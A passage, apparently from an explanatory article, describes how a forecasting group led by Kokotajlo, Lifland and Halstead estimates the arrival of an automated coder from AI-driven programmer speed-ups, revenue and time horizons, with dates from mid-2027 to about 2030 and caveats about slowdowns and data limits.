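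By August, the group no longer relied only on time horizons, partly because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. Its preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on time horizons, gave similar dates. A comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario gave mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace. All four forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows and that governments don't intervene.

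Lifland expects a slowdown if AI hasn't automated much research within a few years, because investment, chip production and the number of researchers can't keep growing at recent rates. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered both figures.

The group assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and doesn't model data as a separate limit. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen his forecast a little, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.
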